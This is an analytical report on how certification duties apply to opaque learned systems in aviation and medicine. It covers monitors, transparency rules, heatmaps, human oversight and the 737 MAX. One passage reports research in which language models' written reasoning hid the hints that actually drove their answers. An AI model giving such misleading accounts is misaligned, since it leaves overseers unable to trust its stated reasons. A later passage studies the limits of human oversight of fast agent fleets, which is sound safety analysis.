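A "safety net" avoids the need for a general proof by checking every answer in advance. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, built such systems for simplified horizontal and vertical versions of the ACAS X family, to which ACAS Xu belongs:

1. They started from a complete table of correct advice for a grid of situations.
2. They trained networks on the whole table. Memorising it was the aim, so they did not need separate test data.
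3. They ran the networks on every entry and stored each mistake, with the right answer, in a small correction table.
4. In flight, the system rounds the situation to the nearest grid point, looks in the correction table and uses the network only if it finds no entry there.

The horizontal networks were right at 99.65% of about 2.2 million grid points, and the vertical networks at 97.77% of about 36 million. With the corrections, both systems match the table at every grid point. Even a poor network can be made safe in this sense, but it needs a larger correction table.

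The guarantee holds, but it doesn't show that advice for the nearest grid point is right for the aircraft's actual position. In the horizontal system, the grid's bearings are on average 9 degrees apart. That system also assumes that both aircraft always fly at 200 feet a second.

The memory saving is also doubtful. Christensen and colleagues compare their systems, which take about 5 and 223 mebibytes, with the 4 gibibytes that a table for ACAS X would need. But the simplified tables hold only one piece of advice per grid point, so a plain list with one byte per point would take about 2 mebibytes for the horizontal version and 35 for the vertical one. Safety nets may still save memory for the full system, but this experiment doesn't establish that. They can't help a runway detector, because nobody has a complete table of correct answers for camera images.

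### When limits from outside work

A monitor can bound the harm only if engineers can specify the unsafe state, sensors can detect in time that the system is approaching it, and a known safe action leads away from it.

All three conditions hold for an aircraft near terrain. The unsafe state is flying too low to recover, altimeters and terrain maps can measure it, and climbing is nearly always safe. Landing is an exception because the aircraft has to approach the ground, so the monitor needs separate limits near a runway. For a function like this, the duty to explain how a component works still applies, but the maker meets it with a different kind of evidence, by explaining the limit and showing that it holds whatever the network outputs.

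The conditions hold only partly for an insulin pump controlled by a learned model. Doctors can define the unsafe state as blood glucose below about 3.9 millimoles per litre, and a sensor under the skin can measure it with a delay of several minutes. Finding a safe action is harder. A monitor can stop the pump, but the insulin already in the body keeps working for hours, and leaving the pump off for too long is also dangerous, especially in type 1 diabetes.

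The monitor therefore has to limit doses in advance. Suppose one unit of insulin lowers a patient's glucose by 2.5, the current reading is 7.0 and the monitor has to keep it from falling below 4.0. It can allow at most 1.2 units to be active at once. If exercise makes the patient more sensitive, so that one unit lowers glucose by 4.0, 1.2 units would bring the reading down to 2.2, which is dangerously low. The monitor reduces the risk, but its limit depends on the patient's insulin sensitivity, which changes from day to day.

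Medical advice in free text mostly fails to meet the conditions. "Rest and see how you feel tomorrow" is sensible advice for a sore knee but could be fatal for someone having a heart attack, so nobody can define harmful advice by its wording alone. The system can hold back an answer while checking it, whereas an autopilot can't hold back its commands for long. But refusing to answer isn't reliably safe, because a patient with chest pain may need to be told to call an ambulance. A fixed rule can show an emergency number whenever someone types "chest pain", but it will miss a patient who describes the pain as an elephant sitting on them.

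Formal verification doesn't fill this gap. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) explains that the number of possible texts grows exponentially with their length, so checking them all is infeasible unless someone can describe the permitted inputs compactly. With a vocabulary of 50,000 word fragments, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible texts just 20 fragments long.

Researchers have tried verifying a small filter instead. One benchmark in the 2025 competition included a network of about 4,000 parameters that classifies medical queries. The tools had to prove that the network gives the right class throughout a region containing a query and its paraphrases. But a separate language model first converts each query into numbers, and the proof doesn't cover that step or any phrasings that fall outside the region.

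### EASA's safety risk mitigation

EASA includes this approach in Issue 02 of its Concept Paper. The "AI safety risk mitigation" block is for applicants that only partly meet the objectives for explainability and learning assurance, because they may not always be able to open the "AI black box" far enough.

After planning all its other assurance work, an applicant decides whether to add an extra layer of protection. The need is greater for more autonomous systems and more critical functions, and the applicant also considers relevant in-service experience. The usual protection is a monitor that disables the AI system and hands over to a traditional backup. EASA also suggests letting the user switch the function off, but this won't help with the Level 3 systems in EASA's Proposed Issue 03 if no user is present.

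The block sensibly does not allow a monitor to make up for a missing safety assessment or weak information security. The safety assessment must also cover the monitor, and may require it to be independent of the learned component.

It is less clear how much protection is enough. EASA wants it to be "commensurate with the residual risk/unknown", but the unknown part is hard to measure when nobody can explain the network. The safest reading is that the applicant should assume the worst output at every moment, as with the terrain monitor. Even then, a monitor may not be enough to get a network approved for the most critical functions, because the same paper excluded learned components at levels A and B.

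### Moving the burden to the monitor

A protective system can itself cause an accident. In October 2008 a Qantas Airbus A330 twice pitched nose-down off Western Australia without any command from the pilots, injuring more than 100 people. A faulty unit had sent false readings of the angle between the wings and the airflow, and the flight computers reacted as though the nose were too high. When a monitor limits a component whose workings cannot be explained, safety depends largely on the monitor and its sensors, so they have to meet the strictest requirements.

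This can still be a good trade, because the monitor is usually much easier to certify. The terrain monitor needs only a short formula and a few measurements. Engineers can trace its code to requirements, which they can't do with the network's parameters, and they can measure how often its altimeters fail and install spares.

A monitor can limit an opaque component only if danger is easier to recognise than the right action. Suppose a neural network that uses camera images lines an aircraft up with a taxiway instead of the runway. The terrain monitor gives no warning because the descent looks like a normal landing. To catch the mistake, a monitor has to locate the runway, which is the network's own task. Satellite positioning and an airport map can provide an independent check if the signal is good and the map is up to date. If the only possible check were another such network, the manufacturer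 would have to certify a second opaque component.

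## Information for operators, clinicians and the public

When no monitor can recognise danger, as with most medical advice, the people using the product have to recognise it themselves. For this they depend on the maker's duty of transparency, which covers three kinds of information:

- instructions for use, such as which X-ray views to give the wrist model
- performance and limits, such as how many fractures the model misses and in which patients
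- an explanation of a single output, such as why the model flagged this particular wrist

A model's opacity mainly makes its individual outputs hard to explain. A manufacturer can write instructions based on the intended use, and state limits based on test results, without knowing what happens inside the model.

EASA lists four groups who need explanations of an AI system: its developers, those who certify it, those who work with it, and those who analyse afterwards what it did, such as accident investigators. Developers, certifiers and investigators want technical detail because they need to find errors and establish causes. Pilots and air traffic controllers want information that fits the task and the time they have. For example, a pilot about to land can use the message "runway edge not visible" but not a description of the neural network.

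EASA points out that an explanation that warns of a malfunction will not make users trust the system, and it shouldn't.

### Flight manuals, alerts and device labels

European and American rules require every airliner type to have a flight manual that gives the operating limits, the procedures and anything else crews need to know because of the aircraft's design or handling. This is why Boeing's failure to describe the 737 MAX's nose-down software to pilots drew so much criticism. The manual does not have to explain why each instrument shows what it shows.

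Crew alerts give pilots information at the moment they need it. A red warning calls for immediate action, an amber caution calls for immediate attention and later action, and an advisory may need no action. EASA's flight-deck rule requires makers to design controls and displays so that crews make fewer errors and can recover from those they still make. EASA considers this rule a valid starting point for AI that assists pilots. In air traffic management, no requirement covers human factors in equipment design, so EASA has less to build on there.

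American law requires a medical device's labelling to contain adequate directions for use. Labelling includes the manual and any other written material that accompanies the device. For a prescription device, the directions must enable a licensed practitioner to use it safely and for its intended purpose. The FDA suggests that users of an AI device may also need to know what data the model was trained on, because this affects how well they can expect it to perform.

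### Article 13 of the AI Act

Article 13 of the AI Act requires the maker of a high-risk system to supply instructions that state the system's intended purpose, its tested accuracy, the circumstances that could reduce this accuracy or create risks, and the arrangements for human oversight. Where appropriate, the instructions must also include the system's performance for particular groups of people and relevant information about the training data.

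The article is less clear about single outputs. It requires the system to be transparent enough for deployers (organisations or people that use it in their work, such as hospitals) to "interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". This could mean that a hospital must be able to find out why the model flagged a wrist, or only that it must know what a score of 0.8 means and what to do about it. The second reading, under which the maker of an opaque model can comply, seems more likely because the instructions have to describe the system's ability to explain its output only "where applicable".

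Aviation may adopt a similar approach. EASA describes transparency as the information that users, organisations and authorities need to understand a system's function, limits, assumptions and outputs, explained at a level that suits the context.

Patients receive no information directly under Article 13. Article 86 gives people affected by certain decisions a right to an explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision, but it applies only to the stand-alone uses in Annex III, such as hiring. A rejected job applicant may therefore be entitled to an explanation when a patient whose fracture was missed is not.

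### Model cards

The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance recommends that labelling state that the device uses AI and describe how the AI serves the intended use, what inputs it needs, which other machines it works with, its performance and its known limitations. The agency suggests putting this information in a model card, a short standard summary of a model. One appendix includes an example card, and another shows a card inside the public summary of a 510(k) device.

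For the wrist X-ray product, a card with invented figures might contain:

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Flags possible wrist fractures in adults for a doctor to check |
| Do not use for | Children, or wrists in plaster |
| Input | Two standard views from a listed X-ray machine |
| Training data | 60,000 X-rays from five hospitals |
| Test data | 1,200 X-rays from two other hospitals, 300 of them with a fracture |
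| Fractures found | 92% (95% confidence interval 88% to 95%) |
| Healthy wrists cleared | 88% (86% to 90%) |
| Fractures found in patients over 75 | 34 of 40, or 85% (71% to 93%) |

The last row is the most useful to a doctor in a clinic for older people, but it is also the least certain. The model found a higher share of fractures in younger patients (93%), which may mean it works less well for the over-75s or may be due to chance. A card that gave only the overall figure of 92% would not show this difference.

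The FDA does not seem to have finalized the draft. Its *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* put the final version on the agency's lower-priority list. In February 2026, Covington's *What FDA Guidance Means for the Future of Health Software* (2026) said that those hoping for more comprehensive AI policies would have to keep waiting. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), a June briefing for American legislators, covers final guidance on change control plans and cybersecurity but mentions no final version of this draft. Even if finalized, the guidance would only recommend a model card, and a maker could satisfy the law in another way.

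### What public summaries leave out

The FDA publishes a summary of the evidence for most devices it authorises, and for many devices that summary is the best account available to the public. Three recent studies measured how much these summaries disclose.

*Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025) examined 691 devices cleared up to July 2023. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) covered all 168 devices authorised in 2024. *Regulatory Approval Is Not Enough* (Salih, Díaz and colleagues, 2026) screened 1,105 summaries from 2021 to 2025, excluded 586 that contained no relevant evidence, and scored the remaining 519.

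| Information disclosed | Share of summaries | Study |
|---|---|---|
| Sample size | 46.7% | Lin and colleagues |
| Any demographic data on the people studied | 4.5% | Lin and colleagues |
| Separate results for subgroups | 8.7% | Lin and colleagues |
| Patients' sex | 43.5% | Almarie and colleagues |
| Patients' race or ethnicity | 15.5% | Almarie and colleagues |
| Both sensitivity and specificity | 29.2% | Almarie and colleagues |
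| Subgroup results or other evidence on fairness | 25.0% | Salih and colleagues |
| Records of data and model origins, or other means of audit | 8.3% | Salih and colleagues |
| Any method of explaining outputs | 3.5% | Salih and colleagues |

The percentages from Salih and colleagues are probably too high. The 3.5% represents 18 devices, or 1.6% of the 1,105 summaries they started with, and they counted generic highlighted regions as explanations.

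Disclosure about subgroups is improving. Lin and colleagues found subgroup results for 2.5% of devices cleared before 2021 and 19.3% of those cleared later. Salih and colleagues found evidence on fairness in 12.8% of summaries in 2021 and 33.5% in 2025, but the share with evidence on how people would use the device fell from 36.2% to 16.2% over the same period.

The full file submitted to the FDA may contain subgroup results that the summary omits, and a hospital that buys the device may find them in the manual. But patients and independent researchers can't check the file or the manual.

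Opacity causes hardly any of these gaps, because the maker of an opaque model still knows how many patients it was tested on and how old they were. The duty to disclose performance and limits therefore carries over to learned models unchanged, but American regulators only weakly enforce the duty to disclose them publicly. Lin and colleagues note that AI devices, unlike drugs, have no predefined standards for reporting efficacy, safety and risk.

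Better reporting alone would not be enough, because many of the studies are small. Among devices that disclosed a sample size, the median was 300. If 30% of 300 patients had a fracture, and over-75s accounted for the same share of the fractures as on the model card, the maker would be estimating the device's accuracy for older patients from about 12 fractures.

### Heatmaps

The maker of an AI system can supply a wrong explanation of a single output without knowing it is wrong. For images, the usual explanation is a heatmap, also called a saliency map. The simplest method for producing one measures how much a slight change in each pixel would change the model's score.

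It is easy to calculate by hand how much each input changes the learned sink-rate alarm's score. At a height of 200 metres and a sink rate of 10 metres a second, sinking one metre a second faster raises the score by 1.4 × 0.8 − 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.94. Flying 100 metres higher lowers it by 1.4 × 1.7 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 2.92. For an image, the software does the same calculation for every pixel and colours the pixels with the largest effects.

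The same method fails at 200 metres and a descent rate of 5 metres a second. The alarm's two internal quantities, *u* and *v*, are both zero and stay at zero after any small change, so neither input seems to have any effect. The map would be blank, even though the alarm is silent because the aircraft is sinking slowly. Some methods avoid this by comparing the input with a reference, such as a black image, but the map then depends on the choice of reference.

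In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues tested whether saliency maps depend on what a network has learned. They replaced a trained network's parameters with random numbers, layer by layer, which erased its learning and should have completely changed any map that reflected it. Some methods passed, but others produced nearly the same map as before because they mostly traced edges in the picture. In 2021, another group tested eight methods on chest X-rays. The checks included whether the maps marked the disease and whether two similarly trained networks gave similar maps. Every method failed at least one check.

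A heatmap can still be useful to a doctor, who can look at the highlighted part of the wrist and decide whether the bone is broken. But it doesn't show whether the model reacted to the crack or to the swelling around it. EASA suggests such heatmaps (saliency maps) as one possible method for image networks and calls its list of methods illustrative. Given their limits, a much stronger recommendation would not be justified.

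### Written reasoning

A language model can write out its reasoning before it answers, which looks much more like a real explanation. In 2025, Anthropic researchers tested whether this reasoning reveals what drove the answer. They added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a particular option. If a model then switched to the hinted option, the hint had evidently influenced it. In those cases, the written reasoning of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint only 25% of the time, and that of DeepSeek R1 39%.

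Both models are now old, and the rates for current ones may be quite different. The test was also hard, because a model can follow a simple hint without working anything out. Later in 2025, the evaluation group METR used more complicated hints, which a model could hardly use without writing down the steps, and the reasoning nearly always revealed the hints.

In a clinic, the hint might come from the doctor. If a doctor types "I think this is gout", the model may agree because the doctor suggested it, but cite the patient's swollen toe as its reason. The toe is swollen, so the argument may be good even though it isn't why the model agreed.

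The model's written reasoning is enough for the doctor, who can check the argument against the patient and a textbook, but not for an investigator who wants to know why the model misdiagnosed someone. If the doctor's wrong guess caused the error, the model may make the same error whenever a doctor guesses wrong, and nothing in the written reasoning would show this.

### When a clinician can "independently review the basis"

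In the United States, an explanation can determine whether the FDA regulates a piece of software at all. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts software that supports clinical decisions if it meets four conditions:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from laboratory tests, or signals and patterns from other measuring systems.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines.
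3. It supports health professionals with recommendations on prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. Its purpose includes enabling the professional to "independently review the basis" for each recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

Like most AI devices on the market, the wrist product fails the first condition because it analyses images. The fourth condition matters for models that work from medical records.

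The FDA issued its current guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), on 6 January and corrected it on 29 January. It recommends that makers meet the fourth condition by identifying the inputs and describing in plain language how they developed and validated the algorithm. The output should also give relevant facts about the patient and point out missing data. Software for urgent decisions can't qualify, because the doctor would have no time to review anything. In a comment on the 6 January text, National Law Review warned that "time-critical" could describe many healthcare settings.

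A lenient reader of the guidance can argue that an opaque model qualifies. The FDA lists AI among the acceptable methods and expects adequate background information "regardless of the complexity of the software". On this reading, the "basis" is the data and validation studies, which the maker of an opaque model can describe as well as any other maker can. The Wireless-Life Sciences Alliance's *FDA CDS Guidance* (2026) stresses that using AI does not by itself trigger regulation, which depends on whether a clinician can assess the basis of the output.

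One of the FDA's own examples supports a strict reading. In it, software trained on 100,000 cases from ten sites uses a patient's records to suggest follow-up options after a mammogram. The software fails the fourth condition because its maker does not adequately disclose the inputs, gives too little detail about the datasets, and does not tell the doctor which "key variables" influenced the recommendation. Better documentation would fix the first two problems, but the third requires an explanation of each recommendation.

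The strict reading fits the statute better, because a doctor who knows only that a model is usually right has to rely primarily on the model, which the fourth condition is meant to prevent.

An opaque model can still pass if it gives the doctor something to check. Suppose a language model reads a patient's records and suggests lower doses of a drug to consider, citing the drug's official label and the patient's latest kidney test. The doctor can check both without knowing how the model found them. A network that turns 200 entries in the records into "17% risk, consider an earlier scan" gives the doctor nothing similar to check. Its maker could add a list of key variables, but the methods for producing these lists have much the same weaknesses as heatmaps.

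Software that fails the test is a medical device, and its maker can still sell it by meeting the FDA's device requirements, which often include a review before sale. This is sensible, because evidence that someone else has checked then substitutes for an explanation that the doctor can check. The weakness is that makers decide for themselves, at least at first, whether their software is exempt.

The FDA also no longer intends to enforce device requirements for software that gives only one recommendation, provided that only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. A single recommendation is harder to question than a list, so the fourth condition now matters more. The Congressional Research Service calls the agency's recent changes in this area "somewhat deregulatory".

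### Whether performance matters more than explanation

Many people in medicine think this focus on explanation is misplaced. Doctors have prescribed lithium for bipolar disorder for decades, although nobody fully knows how it works. Regulators approve drugs like this because trials show they help patients. On this view, a model that finds 92% of fractures in a good trial needs no explanation, and a plausible but false explanation could do harm.

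Many American hospitals have used the Epic Sepsis Model to detect sepsis. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model missed 67% of patients with sepsis while raising alerts for 18% of all hospitalised patients. Counting the model's errors revealed the missed cases. An explanation beside each alert would not have done so, because the missed patients had no alert to explain.

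But few AI devices meet the standard of evidence set for drugs. Abulibdeh and colleagues could link only 34 of 1,357 authorised AI devices to registered trials. Only three of the trials tested the effect on outcomes that matter to patients, such as survival, and nine reported any results for subgroups. The researchers relied on links in the FDA's summaries, so they probably missed some trials, but the true number would have to be many times higher for the evidence to resemble that for new drugs.

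Lithium is also better understood than an opaque model. Doctors know that the kidneys remove it from the body, so they can predict that it will be dangerous for someone with kidney failure, even if no such patient took part in a trial. Nobody understands the wrist model this well, so its maker can warn users mainly about the patients and conditions it tested.

Users need to know when not to rely on a system, but this doesn't always require an explanation. EASA wants an AI system to indicate how confident it is in its output, and to check whether its inputs are within the operational design domain. A maker can test stated confidence without understanding the model. If the wrist model gives 200 patients a 90% chance of a fracture, about 180 of them should have one.

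A model can be confident and wrong about an unfamiliar image, such as a child's growth plate. Checking the patient's age before running the model would prevent that error, because the maker knows the product is only for adults. It is much harder to guard against a condition that nobody listed, such as an airport without approach lights. A heatmap that highlights the approach lights instead of the runway might alert an engineer to the problem before the model enters service, but a pilot would have no time to study one during a landing.

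## What a duty of human oversight assumes

Information about a system's limits prevents harm only if somebody can act on it in time. Safety law therefore often requires human oversight as well, meaning that a named person can monitor the system, understand its limits, and override or stop it.

### Three kinds of oversight

Suppose a hospital has a learned model that adjusts a patient's drip of blood-pressure medicine. A nurse could oversee it in three ways:

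- approving each action: the model proposes a new rate, and the pump changes only when the nurse accepts it
- supervising with power to intervene: the model changes the rate itself, while the nurse watches and can stop it or reverse the change
- setting limits in advance: the nurse enters a highest and a lowest rate, and the model works between them with nobody watching

The difference matters most when the nurse is busy. If the nurse has to approve each change, the pump stays at the old rate, which may or may not be safe. If the nurse only supervises, a wrong change takes effect. Limits on the rate work without anyone's attention, but a rate within them can still be wrong for the patient that day.

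Requiring approval for each change takes a lot of attention, even though it looks like the safest choice. If the model proposes a change every five minutes, one patient generates 144 requests in a 12-hour shift. A nurse who found the first hundred sensible will probably not study the next one closely. The hospital's records will then show a human decision, even though the nurse approved the change without really considering it.

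### Rules for flight crews

Aviation has unusually detailed rules on what a maker may expect of the people in charge. Section 25.1302 of the American standards for transport aircraft, online as eCFR's *Installed systems and equipment for use by the flightcrew*, requires the maker to show that qualified crew trained on the equipment can safely perform every task it involves. Where the equipment's behaviour matters to the crew, it must be predictable and unambiguous, and the crew must be able to intervene in a way that suits the task. As far as practicable, the equipment must also help them manage the mistakes people make in ordinary service. The maker does not have to plan for reckless or malicious pilots. The European version, in EASA's *CS 25.1301 Function and installation*, assumes a crew acting in good faith.

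Section 25.1309, which the FAA rewrote in *System Safety Assessments* (2024), also requires the aircraft to alert the crew to unsafe conditions early enough for them to respond. The same rules account for human limits by classing a failure as "hazardous", the second-worst grade, if it overloads the crew so badly that they "cannot be relied upon to perform their tasks accurately or completely".

The FAA wants to apply these existing rules to the relationship between pilots and AI, unless AI brings risks that other automation does not. This seems workable for a learned component with only a few visible behaviours, such as a marker that either shows the runway or is replaced by a warning. It is much harder to see how a system that chooses its own manoeuvres could be "predictable and unambiguous" to a crew when even its designers can't predict it.

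These rules also depend on pilots being licensed and tested. A 737 captain holds a licence, a medical certificate and a rating for that aircraft type, and must pass regular simulator checks. The manufacturer can therefore assume a good deal about the pilot's skill and health. Most organisations that use AI have no equivalent. A radiologist has a medical licence, but nobody examines radiologists on the model their hospital has bought, and a manager who oversees hiring software may have had an hour's training.

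### Usability tests for medical devices

Medical device makers can't choose their users as strictly as aviation can, so they test the device with people like the eventual users. The maker lists the critical tasks, those where a mistake could cause serious harm. Nurses, patients or doctors then perform these tasks without help in realistic conditions, and the maker studies every error and near miss. The FDA's human factors guidance recommends at least 15 people from each distinct user group.

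Fifteen people are enough to find common problems with a design. If one user in ten would misread a display, there is about a 79% chance that at least one of the 15 will. The test is less suited to checking whether people catch a model's errors. In a session where the wrist X-ray model is right every time, all 15 doctors could pass by agreeing with it. The maker has to include cases that the model gets wrong and measure how often the doctors overrule it.

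### Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act requires makers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. The text is available as European Commission's *Article 14*. The system must enable its overseers, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

- understand its capabilities and limits and watch for anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated output
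- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or to disregard or reverse what it produces
- intervene, or stop it in a safe state

The maker can build the necessary measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. The article mostly leaves open which of the three kinds of oversight to use. It strictly requires approval only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a list. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, although EU or national law can waive this for police and border work.

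European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the deployer's duties. A deployer, such as a hospital or employer, must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system and suspend its use if it has reason to think that using it as instructed could create a risk. It otherwise remains free to organise its own staff and resources.

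*Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act's focus on makers does not adequately address design and context as causes of automation bias. A maker can warn radiologists about the bias in the manual, but the hospital decides whether they have two minutes or twenty seconds for each image. With only twenty seconds, a radiologist who knows about the bias may still accept whatever the model suggests.

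### Who decides at each EASA level

EASA's classification of AI depends largely on who has authority, which it defines as the ability to make decisions without another's approval. The EASA concept paper of 2024 divides each of its three upper levels in two:

| Level | Who decides | Who acts | User's authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | The user, with information from the AI | The user | Full |
| 1B | The user, with options from the AI | The user | Full |
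| 2A | The AI, but the user directs it and can check every decision | The AI | Full |
| 2B | The AI takes some decisions while the user supervises | The AI and the user | Partial |
| 3A | The AI, but the user can override some decisions | The AI | Limited, after an alert |
| 3B | The AI | The AI | None |

A system that suggests a radio frequency for the pilot to accept or change is at Level 1B. One that decides to continue an automatic landing is at Level 2A if the pilot can still abandon the approach. An applicant has to classify a system by the highest level it can reach, even if it usually operates at a lower one, and choose the higher level when in doubt. This sensibly prevents applicants from classifying an almost autonomous system by its least autonomous mode.

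Pilots' representatives want AI authority to stop well short of Level 3. The European Cockpit Association told Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, an article in the aviation training press, that humans must remain the only decision-makers, and warned against giving AI even limited operational authority in safety-critical work. Taken literally, this would rule out Level 2B. It is also stricter than current practice for conventional automation, since flight computers on many airliners already block commands that would stall the aircraft. Pilots have an interest in keeping their jobs, but they also know better than most people what it is like to take over from malfunctioning automation.

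According to mefby, EASA's Proposed Issue 03 offers two substitutes for continuous human monitoring at Level 3, where the user may be remote or absent. Under "remote oversight", a person at a distance steps in when the system raises an alert. Under "delegated oversight", an independent system does the monitoring and imitates an attentive human.

Delegated and remote oversight are both supposed to satisfy Article 14, but delegated oversight fits the wording badly because the article requires oversight by "natural persons". EASA may have room for this interpretation, since aviation rules only have to take the article into account. Delegated oversight is in substance a run-time monitor and has the same limits. The weakness of remote oversight is that the person learns only of problems the system itself detects.

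Level 3 may be far off for aircraft. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that EASA expects no approvals at Level 2 or 3A before 2035, and approvals at 3B in 2050. Outside aviation, companies already let software agents work without anyone approving their individual actions.

### Five premises

When a maker relies on a person to catch a system's errors, it is making an argument with five premises:

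1. The person notices that something is wrong.
2. They understand it well enough to choose the right response.
3. They have time to respond.
4. They have the authority and the means to act.
5. They do not share the machine's error.

The argument requires all five premises to hold. If each held nine times out of ten, independently of the others, they would all hold only 59% of the time, and the overseer would cut the number of harmful errors by a factor of about 2.4. That is useful, but far less than the earlier autopilot example required, where the monitor could fail no more than once in 100,000 dangerous commands. Article 14 covers four of the premises in some form but does not mention time, whereas Section 25.1309 requires that crews can act "in a timely manner".

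In a cockpit, the premises hold for some faults and not for others. If a learned runway detector lines the aircraft up with a taxiway on a clear day, the pilots can see the mistake through the window. They don't need to know what confused the detector, and they have the authority and training to climb away. At a sink rate of 4 metres a second, they have 50 seconds before reaching the ground from 200 metres, but only five from 20 metres. Snow is the worst case because it can hide the runway from the pilots as well as the camera, leaving the pilots least able to help when the detector is most likely to fail.

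Human oversight looks easier in a radiology reading room. The radiologist has the same X-ray as the model, can judge whether the bone is broken without understanding the model, and signs the final report. There is usually time to check, and the hospital can call a patient back the next day. Missed fractures are harder to catch because the model gives no alert for them, so the radiologist has to examine every image as carefully as before. This removes much of the time saving that may have been why the hospital bought the product.

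The fifth premise is also doubtful there. The wrist model misses 8% of fractures. If a radiologist working alone misses 10%, and the two sets of misses are independent, both miss only 0.8% of fractures. If both overlook the same faint cracks, the figure could be as high as 8%. Seeing the model's answer first may also sway the radiologist, so the order of the two readings can affect how much protection the second one gives.

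Nearly all the premises fail for a fleet of software agents (programs built on language models that carry out tasks in many steps). If 200 agents maintain a company's software and customer records, and each takes an action every two seconds, together they take 6,000 actions a minute. A person who needs five seconds to read each action can check 12 a minute, or one in 500. If another program picks out the most suspicious 1%, that still leaves 60 a minute, five times as many as the person can read.

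Understanding what the agents are doing is no easier than noticing it. Copying a file, creating an account and changing a password may each be routine but together amount to a theft. By the time the overseer works this out, the agents have finished. The overseer can stop the whole fleet, but stopping it halfway through moving customer records may leave the records in a worse state than finishing or never starting. A stop button alone therefore doesn't satisfy Article 14's requirement of a safe halt. If the overseer uses a language model to summarise what the agents are doing, the summary may repeat the agents' mistakes.

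The company can still set limits in advance. It can deny the agents access to backups, cap what they spend, and hold payments and permanent deletions until a person approves them. If five requests a minute still need approval, the overseer has 12 seconds for each, which is enough for simple cases. The limits will not prevent harm that builds up from permitted actions.

The duty of oversight therefore carries over to radiology, but it requires new evidence from tests of radiologists and the model together on cases that the model gets wrong. In the cockpit, it carries over for faults that pilots can see and have time to correct. Fast agents act too quickly for people to approve every action or supervise them continuously, so a regulator that accepts a human "in the loop" as proof of their safety is relying on oversight that doesn't take place.

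### The Boeing 737 MAX

The two 737 MAX crashes show that an assumption about human oversight can fail badly, even in an industry that licenses and trains its operators. Boeing gave the MAX larger engines than earlier 737s and mounted them further forward, which changed how the aircraft handled with its nose high. To compensate, it added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). MCAS was part of the existing speed trim system and, according to the FAA's *Technical Advisory Board on the Design Change to the B737 MAX* (2020), improved handling at certain speeds and angles of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air). When a sensor's angle-of-attack reading was too high, MCAS tilted the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down.

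Boeing left MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The FAA specialists responsible for training requirements had agreed to this because they believed MCAS would activate only in extreme high-speed manoeuvres. According to Flying, Boeing provided no specific training because it expected pilots to recognise an MCAS fault as runaway trim, a familiar emergency in which the stabiliser moves without a command.

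Boeing also assumed that pilots would react in about four seconds. This assumption allowed it to grade an unintended activation in normal flight as "major" rather than "catastrophic", and a design that relied on one sensor was acceptable at that grade. A committee of the US House of Representatives later found that a Boeing test pilot had needed more than ten seconds to react in a simulator in 2012 and had judged the outcome catastrophic. When Boeing tested its assumption in the simulator, it moved the stabiliser but left out the false warnings that a failed sensor would also cause.

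Lion Air Flight 610 took off from Jakarta on 29 October 2018 with one of its two angle-of-attack sensors reading about 21 degrees too high. The captain's control column shook, falsely warning of a stall, and alerts told the crew that their speed and altitude readings disagreed. Then MCAS pushed the nose down. Each time a pilot corrected this with the trim switch and let go, MCAS reset and gave another nose-down command five seconds later (FAA, 2020). Each command moved the stabiliser by a fixed amount regardless of its current position, so repeated commands could move it too far for the crew to hold the nose up with the elevator alone. The crew countered MCAS more than 20 times before the aircraft hit the sea. An alert that the two sensors disagreed might have helped them, but it worked only if the airline had chosen an optional indicator.

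The day before, another crew had faced the same fault in the same aircraft and survived. They had a third pilot in the cockpit, and they switched off the electric trim and flew on by hand. A safeguard is weak if it needs a third pilot to work.

In an emergency directive on 7 November, the FAA told crews to use a revised procedure for runaway trim. The crew of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 therefore had more guidance when their aircraft developed a similar fault on 10 March 2019. They switched off the electric trim, but apparently could not turn the manual trim wheel against the force of the air on the tail. They switched the electric trim back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. The two crashes killed 346 people, according to AviationPros' *FAA Finalizes its Plan for the Return of Boeing's 737 MAX* (2020).

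The Ethiopian crew left the engines at take-off power, so the aircraft flew too fast for the manual trim wheel to work. Critics are right to fault them for this, but it doesn't justify Boeing's assumption. A maker that relies on pilots as its safeguard has to allow for ordinary mistakes by people facing several false warnings at once.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator, reached a similar view in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (September 2019). It was concerned that the pilots had not responded as Boeing's hazard assessments assumed, and that FAA guidance allowed such assumptions without clear direction on the effect of multiple alerts. Its seven recommendations included better methods for validating assumptions about pilots and, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2019) reported, similar reassessments of most other passenger aircraft.

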